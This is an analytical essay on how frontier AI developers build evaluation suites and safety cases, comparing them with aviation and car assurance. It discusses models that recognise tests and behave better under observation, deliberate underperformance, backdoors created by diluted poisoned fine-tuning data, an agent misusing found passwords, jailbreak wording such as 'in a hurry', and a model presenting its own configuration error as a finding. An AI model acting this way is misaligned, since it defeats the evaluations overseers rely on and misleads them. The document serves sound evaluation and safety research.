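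The argument also assumes that a misaligned model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting covertly to cause severe harm, and this premise connects the harm to the tests. The DeepMind researchers reasoned that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence and offered a counterexample. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. If one bad change can do that much damage, a model that fails every test of covert action might still be dangerous.

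The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported the claims. They compared how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false:

strength of the evidence = P(results | claim is true) / P(results | claim is false)

Suppose a model that lacks an ability would fail a suite with probability 0.95, while a model that has the ability on tasks like those in the suite might fail with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio for the narrow claim, that the model lacks the ability on such tasks, is then 9.5. Someone who began with even odds should be about 90% confident in that claim after seeing the model fail. But a model that has the ability in real use might fail with probability 0.5, because the tasks differ from real use or because it deliberately underperforms. The ratio for the broader claim, that the model lacks the ability in real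 use, is therefore only 1.9, and the same failure raises confidence from 50% to about 66%.

Barrett and colleagues published no such numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective. Their qualitative assessment follows the same pattern. They judged that the results moderately supported claims about the tasks in the suites but only weakly supported the claims about deployment that the safety case needed.

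### From behaviour back to training data

Engineers might also try to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argued that training data embody the requirements for a model. The training examples take the place of the detailed, low-level requirements from which engineers would program conventional software, so engineers can review the examples much as they would review written requirements. Banks and Ashmore list nine things to establish, including that the data are sufficient, unbiased and consistent with one another.

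They illustrate this with a fictional drone that has to recognise when it has landed. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, reflections might make the altimeter read too high while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The data would then contain readings that look like flight but are labelled "landing". Engineers who found this contradiction could learn that the drone may need another sensor.

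The argument works well for the drone because every example pairs a situation with the correct response. Frontier models, by contrast, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous range of text, which does not specify what the model is supposed to do. A chemistry textbook in that text, for example, does not require the model to help with every chemical question or to refuse. Lee, Zhu and colleagues observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

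Developers later train the model on smaller sets of examples that show how it should behave. The argument is somewhat stronger for these examples, since one that shows a model declining a dangerous request resembles a requirement. But inspecting the examples is not enough to establish how the model will behave.

Banks and Ashmore note that a model's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the network's structure, so the same examples could produce two models that behave differently. They recommend testing for data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small fraction of the training data.

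Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, studied small models trained on deliberately corrupted data. Some of this data had little effect alone but could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger, once the researchers added clean, contrasting data. This is a more serious problem for traceability because neither part of the data explains the behaviour by itself. A team could train a model on the corrupted part, find nothing wrong and approve it, then create the backdoor by adding harmless examples.

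Records of training data remain useful after an incident, because investigators can retrain a model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. But before release, developers have to test the model itself.

### Specifying one hazard at a time

A frontier developer could start the chain by writing requirements for single hazards and leaving most of a model's behaviour unspecified, even if nobody can fully specify a model that does almost anything. Specification is difficult even for narrow systems. Hawkins and Shahbeigi point out that "pedestrian" has no exact definition, and they cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. They conclude that a full specification of a machine-learning component is impractical but a partial one is viable.

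Suppose a company uses a model as a programming agent in 2.4 million work sessions a year. The hazard is that the model finds a password someone left in a file and uses it to enter a system it has no permission to use. The chain might run as follows:

1. Safety requirement: the company accepts at most one such intrusion a year that its monitoring fails to stop.
2. Limit on attempts: the monitoring stops 99% of attempts, so the model may make at most 100 a year.
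3. Limit per opportunity: a usable password is within reach in one session in 50, or 48,000 sessions a year, so the model may use it in at most one in 480 of them.
4. Data requirement: every test item must put a working password within reach during a realistic task, and some tasks must be impossible to finish without it.
5. Grading rule: the model fails an item if it uses the password, even if it completes the task.
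6. Decision: if the failure rate is above one in 480, the company keeps the model off its network.

An auditor can challenge every number here. If passwords are within reach in one session in ten, the limit becomes one in 2,400. If they are still within reach in one session in 50 but monitoring stops only 90% of attempts, the limit becomes one in 4,800. The 99% figure for monitoring is probably the most doubtful, because monitoring is most likely to miss the attempts that a model hides best. Someone also has to define "permission" clearly enough to grade the items. These are ordinary engineering problems, and the company can work on most of them with its own logs.

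The approach works less well for one of the most serious hazards in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns a model that gives a well-funded team the expertise it would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred leading specialists. This hazard is specific and clearly described, but there are no logs for estimating how often it arises, and testing for it directly would mean making a weapon. Experts have to substitute safer tasks, so the chain from hazard to evaluation depends on their judgement in choosing them. They can still write down why they chose those tasks and what score would change the decision, and an auditor could check that they did so before the test.

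Chains for single hazards also do not show that the list of hazards is complete. In the December 2025 rating, all 12 companies scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new categories of risk. A company with such a low score could trace every test item to a requirement and still have no test for a danger it had overlooked.

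## Are the test items relevant to how the model is used?

In the password example, every test item had to put a working password within the model's reach during a realistic task, but the requirement didn't specify what makes a task realistic. Aviation and car engineers would treat this as a question of relevance. The stop-sign team wrote two relevance requirements, one about the camera (DR1) and one about the scenes in its images (DR2). The team didn't need a third to show that a detector able to find signs in photographs has the skill it needs on the road.

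A frontier developer must show that the test items resemble real use, that the tested system matches the one people will use, and that the score measures the property named in the safety claim. A test suite can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. For example, a developer might test the exact chatbot a hospital has installed on a multiple-choice exam built from nurses' real questions. The score would measure how well the chatbot answers exam questions, not whether patients get the right dose.

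### What counts as real use without a declared domain?

A runway detector has an ODD, the declared range of conditions in which it should work, and engineers can check its test images against that range. Developers of general-purpose models declare no such range. The nearest substitutes are the developer's usage policy, studies of real traffic, and a domain declared for a single deployment.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. It is a good starting point for testing safeguards because each prohibition suggests a group of test items, but it contains no information about what people actually ask for or how often.

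Traffic studies show how a model is used, but they go out of date. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day, so it had grown about tenfold within weeks.

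Suppose a chatbot gets a third of election questions wrong and 2% of everything else. A test suite with the same mix of questions as earlier traffic would measure an error rate of about 2.2%. On Election Day the error rate would be about 3.6%, and nearly half of the errors would be on election questions. Testers can correct for this by reporting each category separately and reweighting the results, as with fog and stop signs. They also need to notice that the traffic has changed, so it is worth copying EASA's timeliness property, which is that the data apply to the period of use.

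The kinds of questions people ask can change, as well as the number. Most people asked Claude for information, such as how to register. In judicial races and on ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. A sample could therefore have the right share of election questions but too few whose answers might sway a vote.

Real traffic contains too few examples of rare misuse to be a good basis for test items. Requests that violated Anthropic's election policies appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or roughly five in 250,000. With a count that small, the true rate could plausibly be a third of the estimate or more than twice as high. For misuse, developers should instead derive test items from the hazard, by asking what a capable attacker would try.

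A study of last month's traffic also can't include uses that people will discover only when a stronger model comes out. Outsiders have trouble checking a suite against traffic at all. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI has built a ChatGPT usage explorer from metadata on 8.3 million messages. Metadata can reveal patterns of use, but an auditor would need the messages themselves to judge whether a test item resembles them.

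Declaring a domain works better when someone knows who will use the model and for what. The nonprofit States United did this for voters' questions. Its *AI and Elections* reports that the main round of tests, in early 2026, collected 402 responses about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The testers used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. They varied the browsing history because it might change the result, like glare or fog in an ODD.

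### One firm's own work

Epoch AI has found that a high general score does not guarantee good performance in a particular workplace. It combines results from many benchmarks into an index of capability, and in autumn 2026 it also tested models on its own staff's work. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%.

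In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and found that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard. These six included the two models that top Epoch's index, so leading the index did not mean that a model could take over the firm's work.

One reason is that an index averages over skills, so it can hide weaknesses in some of them. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the earlier Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Fable 5.1, and set a record in mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164, against Fable's 167.

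Another cause is that benchmark items leave out parts of the job. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. Benchmark questions usually come with their conditions already set, so a model can't make this mistake. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that developers sometimes train models with a benchmark in mind, and that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade.

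However, Epoch's tasks don't measure real work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but finds it poor at software engineering. A company that mostly writes software might therefore rank the models differently.

Even real projects can be easier to hand over to a model than a whole job. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best model had completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in a benchmark at least as well as a paid professional. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two others in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that a model could take over a whole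 profession.

For safety claims, this matters most where a threshold refers to a job. Anthropic's threshold for automated research asks whether models could replace all the company's research staff, and planning and running experiments at Epoch is closer to that than solving mathematics problems. A developer could write the requirement on resemblance in two versions:

- For ordinary use: the items come from requests that users of the named product made in the past three months. The developer reports results for each category of request and draws a new sample if any category's share doubles.
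- For misuse: the items represent the steps with which a described type of attacker would need help, and outside experts confirm the match.

An auditor with access to the logs could check fairly mechanically whether the requirement for ordinary use is met. The requirement for misuse depends on expert judgement, but the auditor can at least check whether the description of the attacker fits the hazard.

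### Is the tested system the one people use?

Before anyone uses a model, the developer or its customer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), tools such as web search, and safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The model also exists in several snapshots, or versions saved at different points in training.

The settings alone can change a score a lot. In 2024 Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them exactly because testers often don't report which prompt they used.

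A dispute over an election test shows how such differences affect a safety result. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots, which McQue reported on for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, about 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of all the answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

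Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers worked partly through an API, the interface programmers use. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

That was the right check to make, but its value depends on the number of questions. If the testers put 100 questions to each version and Claude got 33 wrong through the API and 23 wrong on the web, the difference could easily be due to chance. A comparison that small could miss a safeguard that prevented almost a third of the errors. With 1,000 questions each, a gap of ten percentage points would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

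Anthropic had also recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice. Even if the testers had used only the website, some of Claude's behaviour there may have changed since the test. Under the aviation rule for software tools, such a change would require new tests.

NPR also ran its own test, which drew a different objection. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but most produced lists of candidates after the reporters said that the user was "in a hurry". OpenAI responded that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. How much that matters depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI has a point if the claim is that few voters receive such lists, since requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations.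 But the test is highly relevant to the claim that chatbots do not recommend candidates, because a few ordinary words got most of them to do so.

The claim also determines which system to test. For an inability claim, developers should usually switch the safeguards off, because the claim is about what the model can do and an attacker may find a way around them. For a claim about the risk from a released product, they should leave everything on. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, a company that sells automation software, leaves Claude Fable 5.1 with a second model as a fallback out of its rankings because the combination is not directly comparable. That makes sense for comparing models, but a safety tester would have to include the combination if customers use it.

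Outside testers often work before release, so the snapshot they test may differ from the released model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The snapshot was unavailable for one comparison, so they used the released model instead. They justified this by showing that the two had given very similar results on related measurements. An auditor could ask for similar evidence whenever the tested and released versions differ.

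A requirement on system match might read: "The developer tests the snapshot, system prompt, tools and safeguards that it will release, and records the exact version of each. After any change, it repeats the tests or shows on a stated number of items that the results are the same." This requirement meets all three conditions for carrying over. It is harder to apply when business customers write their own prompts and connect their own tools. A developer can test a range of typical set-ups and state the limits of that range, but any customer set-up outside it is untested.

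### Does the score measure what the claim is about?

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so psychologists infer them from test answers. They call the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure "construct validity".

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, assessed it for language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They found that:

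- 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41% with a widely agreed definition.
- Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be easy to obtain.
- 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended thing.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because when two reviewers read the same article, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review covers academic benchmarks, which may differ from the suites that frontier developers build for release decisions. But the reviewers single out alignment benchmarks as often having contested targets, such as "harmlessness", and safety claims use similar terms.

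The paper gives AIME as an example of a test that can mislead without containing any errors. Students take this mathematics exam without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Scores on it would not predict how well a language model handles problems with larger numbers.

Some researchers look for evidence of validity in the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from measurement theory. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that the scores distinguish that ability from others. If models that do well on one hacking suite also do well on another, that is some evidence that both measure hacking. But if the hacking scores correlate just as strongly with scores on general knowledge tests, the suites may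 be measuring general knowledge.

Agreement among tests cannot show that any of them predicts real harm, because they could all omit the same obstacle. Showing that requires comparing test scores with what people achieve outside the test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made this comparison in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, one group could use the internet and the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute when nothing blocked them.

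Frontier models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks. Yet 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. With so few successes in either group, the trial had little statistical power, and it would have needed roughly 300 people per group for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means AI made success less likely. The group with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

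The trial is good evidence that a test of a model's knowledge does not measure what a novice can do with the model. The participants struggled to get accurate answers on some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In this case the benchmarks would have made the models look more dangerous than they were when novices used them, which is safer than making them look less dangerous. For other users the gap could be smaller. The participants were mostly undergraduates, so the result has little bearing on Anthropic's threshold for a well-funded team. It may also not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

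Trials like this are too slow to repeat for every release. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published theirs about six months after it ended, and by then developers had released newer models. A developer could instead run a trial occasionally and use the results to interpret test scores until the next trial. The requirement might read: "In its safety claim, the developer names the user, the outcome and the size of effect that would matter. The developer cites evidence that links scores on the suite to that outcome, and gives the date of the evidence and the models it covers." An auditor could quickly see whether such evidence existed. For many dangerous outcomes there won't be any, and the developer should then limit its claim to the tasks in the suite.

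### When a model can tell a test from real use

Even a test that closely resembles real use, runs on the released system and measures the right behaviour can give a wrong result if the model recognises it as a test. A road-sign detector can't recognise a test, but a frontier model may detect clues, such as a suspiciously convenient file or a user who never makes typing errors, and behave better because of them.

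Take the programming agent that might use somebody else's password. Let a be the rate at which it does so when it takes the situation for a test, and b the rate when it takes the situation for real. Let s be the probability that it takes a test for a test, and f the probability that it takes real use for a test. Then:

rate in tests = s × a + (1 − s) × b

rate in use = f × a + (1 − f) × b

rate in use − rate in tests = (s − f) × (b − a)

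The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use (s = f) or doesn't act on the difference (a = b). Suppose the agent never uses the password when it suspects a test, and uses it 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests (s) and 20% of real cases (f), it uses the password in one test in 1,000, which is within the limit of one in 480. In real use the rate is one in 125, nearly four times the limit. A larger test suite would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests.

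In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The most recent models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so today's models may well do better.

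A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. To estimate how often models consider this unprompted, testers count their spontaneous remarks about being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The Opus 4.5 snapshot made them less often, in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, even though it was slightly better than Sonnet at identifying tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat the rate of remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

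*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

**More realistic tests** are meant to lower s. Souly and colleagues studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works and built a test environment with the same kind of tools and messages. They then showed models pairs of records, one from the test environment and one from real use at the institute. On ordinary programming tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling the two apart, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models rated the tests as more test-like than real use.

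Some of that may be unavoidable, because models rarely meet such high-stakes situations in real use and have reason to be suspicious when they do. Souly and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem than it seems, because the model would probably also suspect a test if the same situation really arose. In the formula, f would be high as well as s, so the gap would be small. Testers should therefore compare a test with real cases of the same situation rather than with everyday traffic.

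The institute found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models it tested. It acknowledged that it might not catch a model that misbehaved only when highly confident of escaping detection.

**Tests built from real traffic** start from a real user's conversation. Testers delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. This removes many of the clues that a test is artificial, but the earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The differences between source models persisted even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages. Testers can reduce the problem by using conversations from the new model's own family. They can't build these tests for situations that hardly ever appear in the traffic, such as the roughly five violations in Anthropic's sample.

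**Reading internal activations** means checking the numbers a model computes while processing text for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained a simple classifier on these numbers for each of six models, and every classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. That is well above chance but too unreliable to certify any single result, and such a classifier might be responding to differences in topic or style.

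Other researchers, whom Li and colleagues cite, have also suppressed the signal. This changed how the models behaved on safety-relevant tasks, which is evidence that recognition affects behaviour. With the signal suppressed, a tester can try to estimate b directly, but the estimate could be wrong if the suppression leaves some recognition intact or disturbs something else. Suppression also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

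Developers could add a requirement that has no equivalent in the aviation or car documents: "When asked to distinguish the test items from records of real use in the same situation, the model achieves an AUROC of no more than 0.6." The 0.6 limit would be a judgement, and a model that hid its ability to recognise tests could pass. Developers can collect records of a programming agent's use from their own logs, but they have no real cases of an attack on a hospital to compare, so for that situation they can check only whether the tools, files and messages look genuine.

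## What would a complete evaluation suite cover?

A suite can consist entirely of realistic test items and still leave out the conditions in which a model fails. The completeness requirement is meant to prevent this, but completeness is always relative to a list of conditions. The stop-sign images could cover all 1,728 listed combinations and still include no snow. A frontier model evaluation needs both a list and a way to find out what is missing from it.

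### A grid for a chat assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chat assistant responds safely to requests that could lead to harm. Its safety team lists six dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples | Number of values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard type | weapons, fraud, medical advice | 12 |
| Way of asking | plain question, role-play, appeal to authority | 8 |
| Language | English, Hindi, Swahili | 20 |
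| Conversation length | from one message to over 100 | 5 |
| Tool setting | none, web search, running code, both | 4 |
| Kind of user | adult, teenager, professional | 3 |

There are 12 × 8 × 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 115,200 combinations, or cells. If a person needs five minutes to check each item, checking one item per cell takes 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work. One answer per cell would still be weak evidence of how often the assistant fails there.

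How much an untested cell matters depends on the safety claim. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers in 115 cells, or 0.1% of the grid. If ordinary users reach all cells equally often, they get a dangerous answer about once in 1,000 requests. An attacker, however, needs only one of those cells and can tell others about it. Car engineers testing a road-sign detector can weight conditions such as fog by how often they occur, because fog occurs regardless of where the detector is weak. Developers testing safeguards against misuse can't rely on such weights, because attackers look for weak points.

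An inability claim needs a smaller grid. Testers can usually choose the settings in which the model is most capable, such as its best language and all its tools, and use their items to cover different kinds of dangerous task.

### Testing every pair

EASA asks for tests that cover at least all pairs of ODD parameters. For the chat assistant, this would mean that every value of each dimension appears at least once with every value of every other dimension. For example, at least one item would have to combine fraud with Swahili, and at least one would have to combine Swahili with role-play.

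The six dimensions have 1,023 such pairs. Covering them all takes at least 240 items, about 0.2% of the grid, because each item has only one hazard and one language, and there are 20 × 12 = 240 pairs of those. Dividing 1,023 by the 15 pairs that each item covers gives only 69 items, which would be too few.

The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page of the US standards institute, one or two values cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. In one web server, as Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures and two values together caused another 30%. The remaining 30% or so needed three or more, so tests of every pair could have missed them. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, which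 is much more expensive for the chat assistant:

| Combinations covered | Minimum number of items |
| --- | --- |
| Every two values | 240 |
| Every three values | 1,920 |
| Every four values | 9,600 |
| Every five values | 38,400 |
| All six values | 115,200 |

Suppose the assistant explains how to build a weapon only if someone asks in Swahili as part of a role-play. A suite of 240 items contains one request about weapons in Swahili, and that request uses one of eight ways of asking. If the testers chose the way of asking at random, the suite has a one in eight chance of finding the failure.

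It is also uncertain whether AI models fail in the same pattern as ordinary software. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, studied four small models that answer questions about photographs. They degraded each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of damage, each at four strengths), altered the text of each question in 20 ways, and tested all 400 combinations. In one example, a model correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

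For the two Qwen models in the study, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average score would barely have reflected the problem. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Wan and Wang found about 80% with the same number of tests by starting with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail. The models were small and the questions were not about safety, but a frontier developer has records of earlier models and could try the same approach.

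Testing more combinations doesn't cover a dimension that nobody listed. For example, many agents summarise earlier messages when their context window fills up, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found no test of this among 40 benchmarks, although it cites real incidents in which agents lost instructions this way and then took destructive actions. The chat assistant could pass in all 115,200 cells without anyone having tested whether its summaries keep such instructions.

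If the safety team adds a seventh dimension, with the values "summarised" and "not summarised", the grid doubles to 230,400 cells. The minimum for pairs remains 240, because hazard and language still have the most values. Once the team has recognised that a dimension matters, adding it to a pairwise suite therefore requires few extra tests.

### Where the lists come from

Developers of current suites use several methods to decide what to include.

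**Hazard taxonomies** sort possible harms into categories, which testers use as a checklist of what to cover. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, divides hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual ones, and lets users turn off a contextual category that doesn't apply to their product. The taxonomy covers harmful content in a model's answers, so it has no category for harmful actions, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

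*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) takes its categories from laws and policies. Software searches 16 sources for new rules and proposes additions, which people can review. The list has grown from 314 categories in 2024 to 335, and now includes autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An auditor can check this kind of list against the published rules, but it includes a hazard only after someone has written a policy about it.

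The benchmark's test run used 2,680 prompts, one for each combination of 335 categories, four languages and two ways of asking (with and without an appeal to authority), so it covered those three dimensions completely. But for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The run therefore tested only the filters and didn't test either model on any category, even though both got perfect scores.

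**Threat models** start from an attacker and identify the steps the attacker would need help with. They examine a single hazard in more depth than a taxonomy does, but they don't cover hazards for which no one has written a threat model. Evaluators can look for those hazards with the taxonomy in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which starts from properties of the AI system such as autonomy, persistence and control over physical equipment.

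A company may name a risk but not test for it. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's safety framework listed radiological and nuclear weapons as risks but included no benchmarks for either. They could spot this gap because xAI had published its risks and tests together.

A developer's own safety claims can also serve as a list of what an evaluation suite should cover. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) compares existing test prompts with developers' documented claims, so a reader can check which prompts test each claim. Some claims can't be tested with prompts, mostly because they concern a model's internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat.

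In **expert red-teaming**, specialists attack the model in whatever ways they can think of. Because they don't have to follow a list, they can find dimensions that nobody wrote down. But unless they record what they tried, a week without a successful attack is hard to interpret. Fixed benchmarks rarely search this openly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 looked for new forms of known risks, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

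**Automated generation** fills a grid quickly. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) had a language model write prompts for the 420 combinations of 14 hazards, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. With the same number of prompts, the tool exposed nearly twice as many unsafe answers as a fixed data set, though the models tested are now old. People still chose the dimensions, and Ugarte and colleagues mention language as another that testers could add.

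This is partly true even of methods that look inside the model. *RACC* (2026) measures how much of a model's internal representation of safety concepts a set of prompts activates. But it starts with harmful prompts sampled from categories of concern to find those representations.

### Measured gaps by hazard and language

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists for developers to consider. They used a language model to classify 194,955 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

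Most of these were general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so developers may still test those abilities with specialised suites such as RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication. But the study shows that a company couldn't meet the Code with these six benchmarks alone, however many questions they contain.

Counting benchmarks can also make coverage look better than it is. Li, Fung and colleagues sorted their 40 agent benchmarks into ten risk categories. Nine categories had at least three benchmarks, and robustness had none. The category with the most benchmarks, harm from several agents interacting, had nine, but all nine used simulated settings and gave the agents only a restricted set of tools. When the researchers ran 12 models on four benchmarks from three categories, they found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, so a good result in one category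 is a poor substitute for a test in another.

Language coverage is a more familiar gap. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety data sets were only in English. Whether English-only testing hides failures depends on the model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and got no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages.

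For larger models, the average difference in unsafe answers between languages has become small. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of ten languages on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, and to 22.2% in languages with a lot. The gap was 17.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B but under half a point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

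Testing only in English is not enough, even when the average safety gap between languages is small. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Twenty-two configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, were least safe in English. Some prompts were also unusually likely to get an unsafe answer in particular languages, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the prompt's general difficulty and the language. Many of these prompts concerned physical harms such as theft and weapons. A developer that tested every hazard in English but only a few fraud prompts in other languages could miss these problems. Testing every hazard in every language would make it more likely to find them, though a single prompt for each combination might still miss them.

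### Weather and wording

Glare has an angle between fixed limits, and rain can be ordered from none to heavy, so a detector that works on a dry day and in a downpour will probably work in a drizzle. But a model can still fail between two extremes that it handles, even when the changes are measurable, and particularly when they involve text. Wan and Wang's Qwen models answered some questions correctly under single changes and under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, but got 11–14% of those questions wrong under a milder combination. One reason could be that a milder edit may alter a different word.

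Ways of asking have no order, so none lies between slang and role-play, and a model that passes with both may still fail with an appeal to authority. Each way of asking is also very broad; a user could invent any number of role-plays, for example. A safety team could easily list eight ways of asking and omit the one that worked in NPR's election test, which was asking as a user in a hurry.

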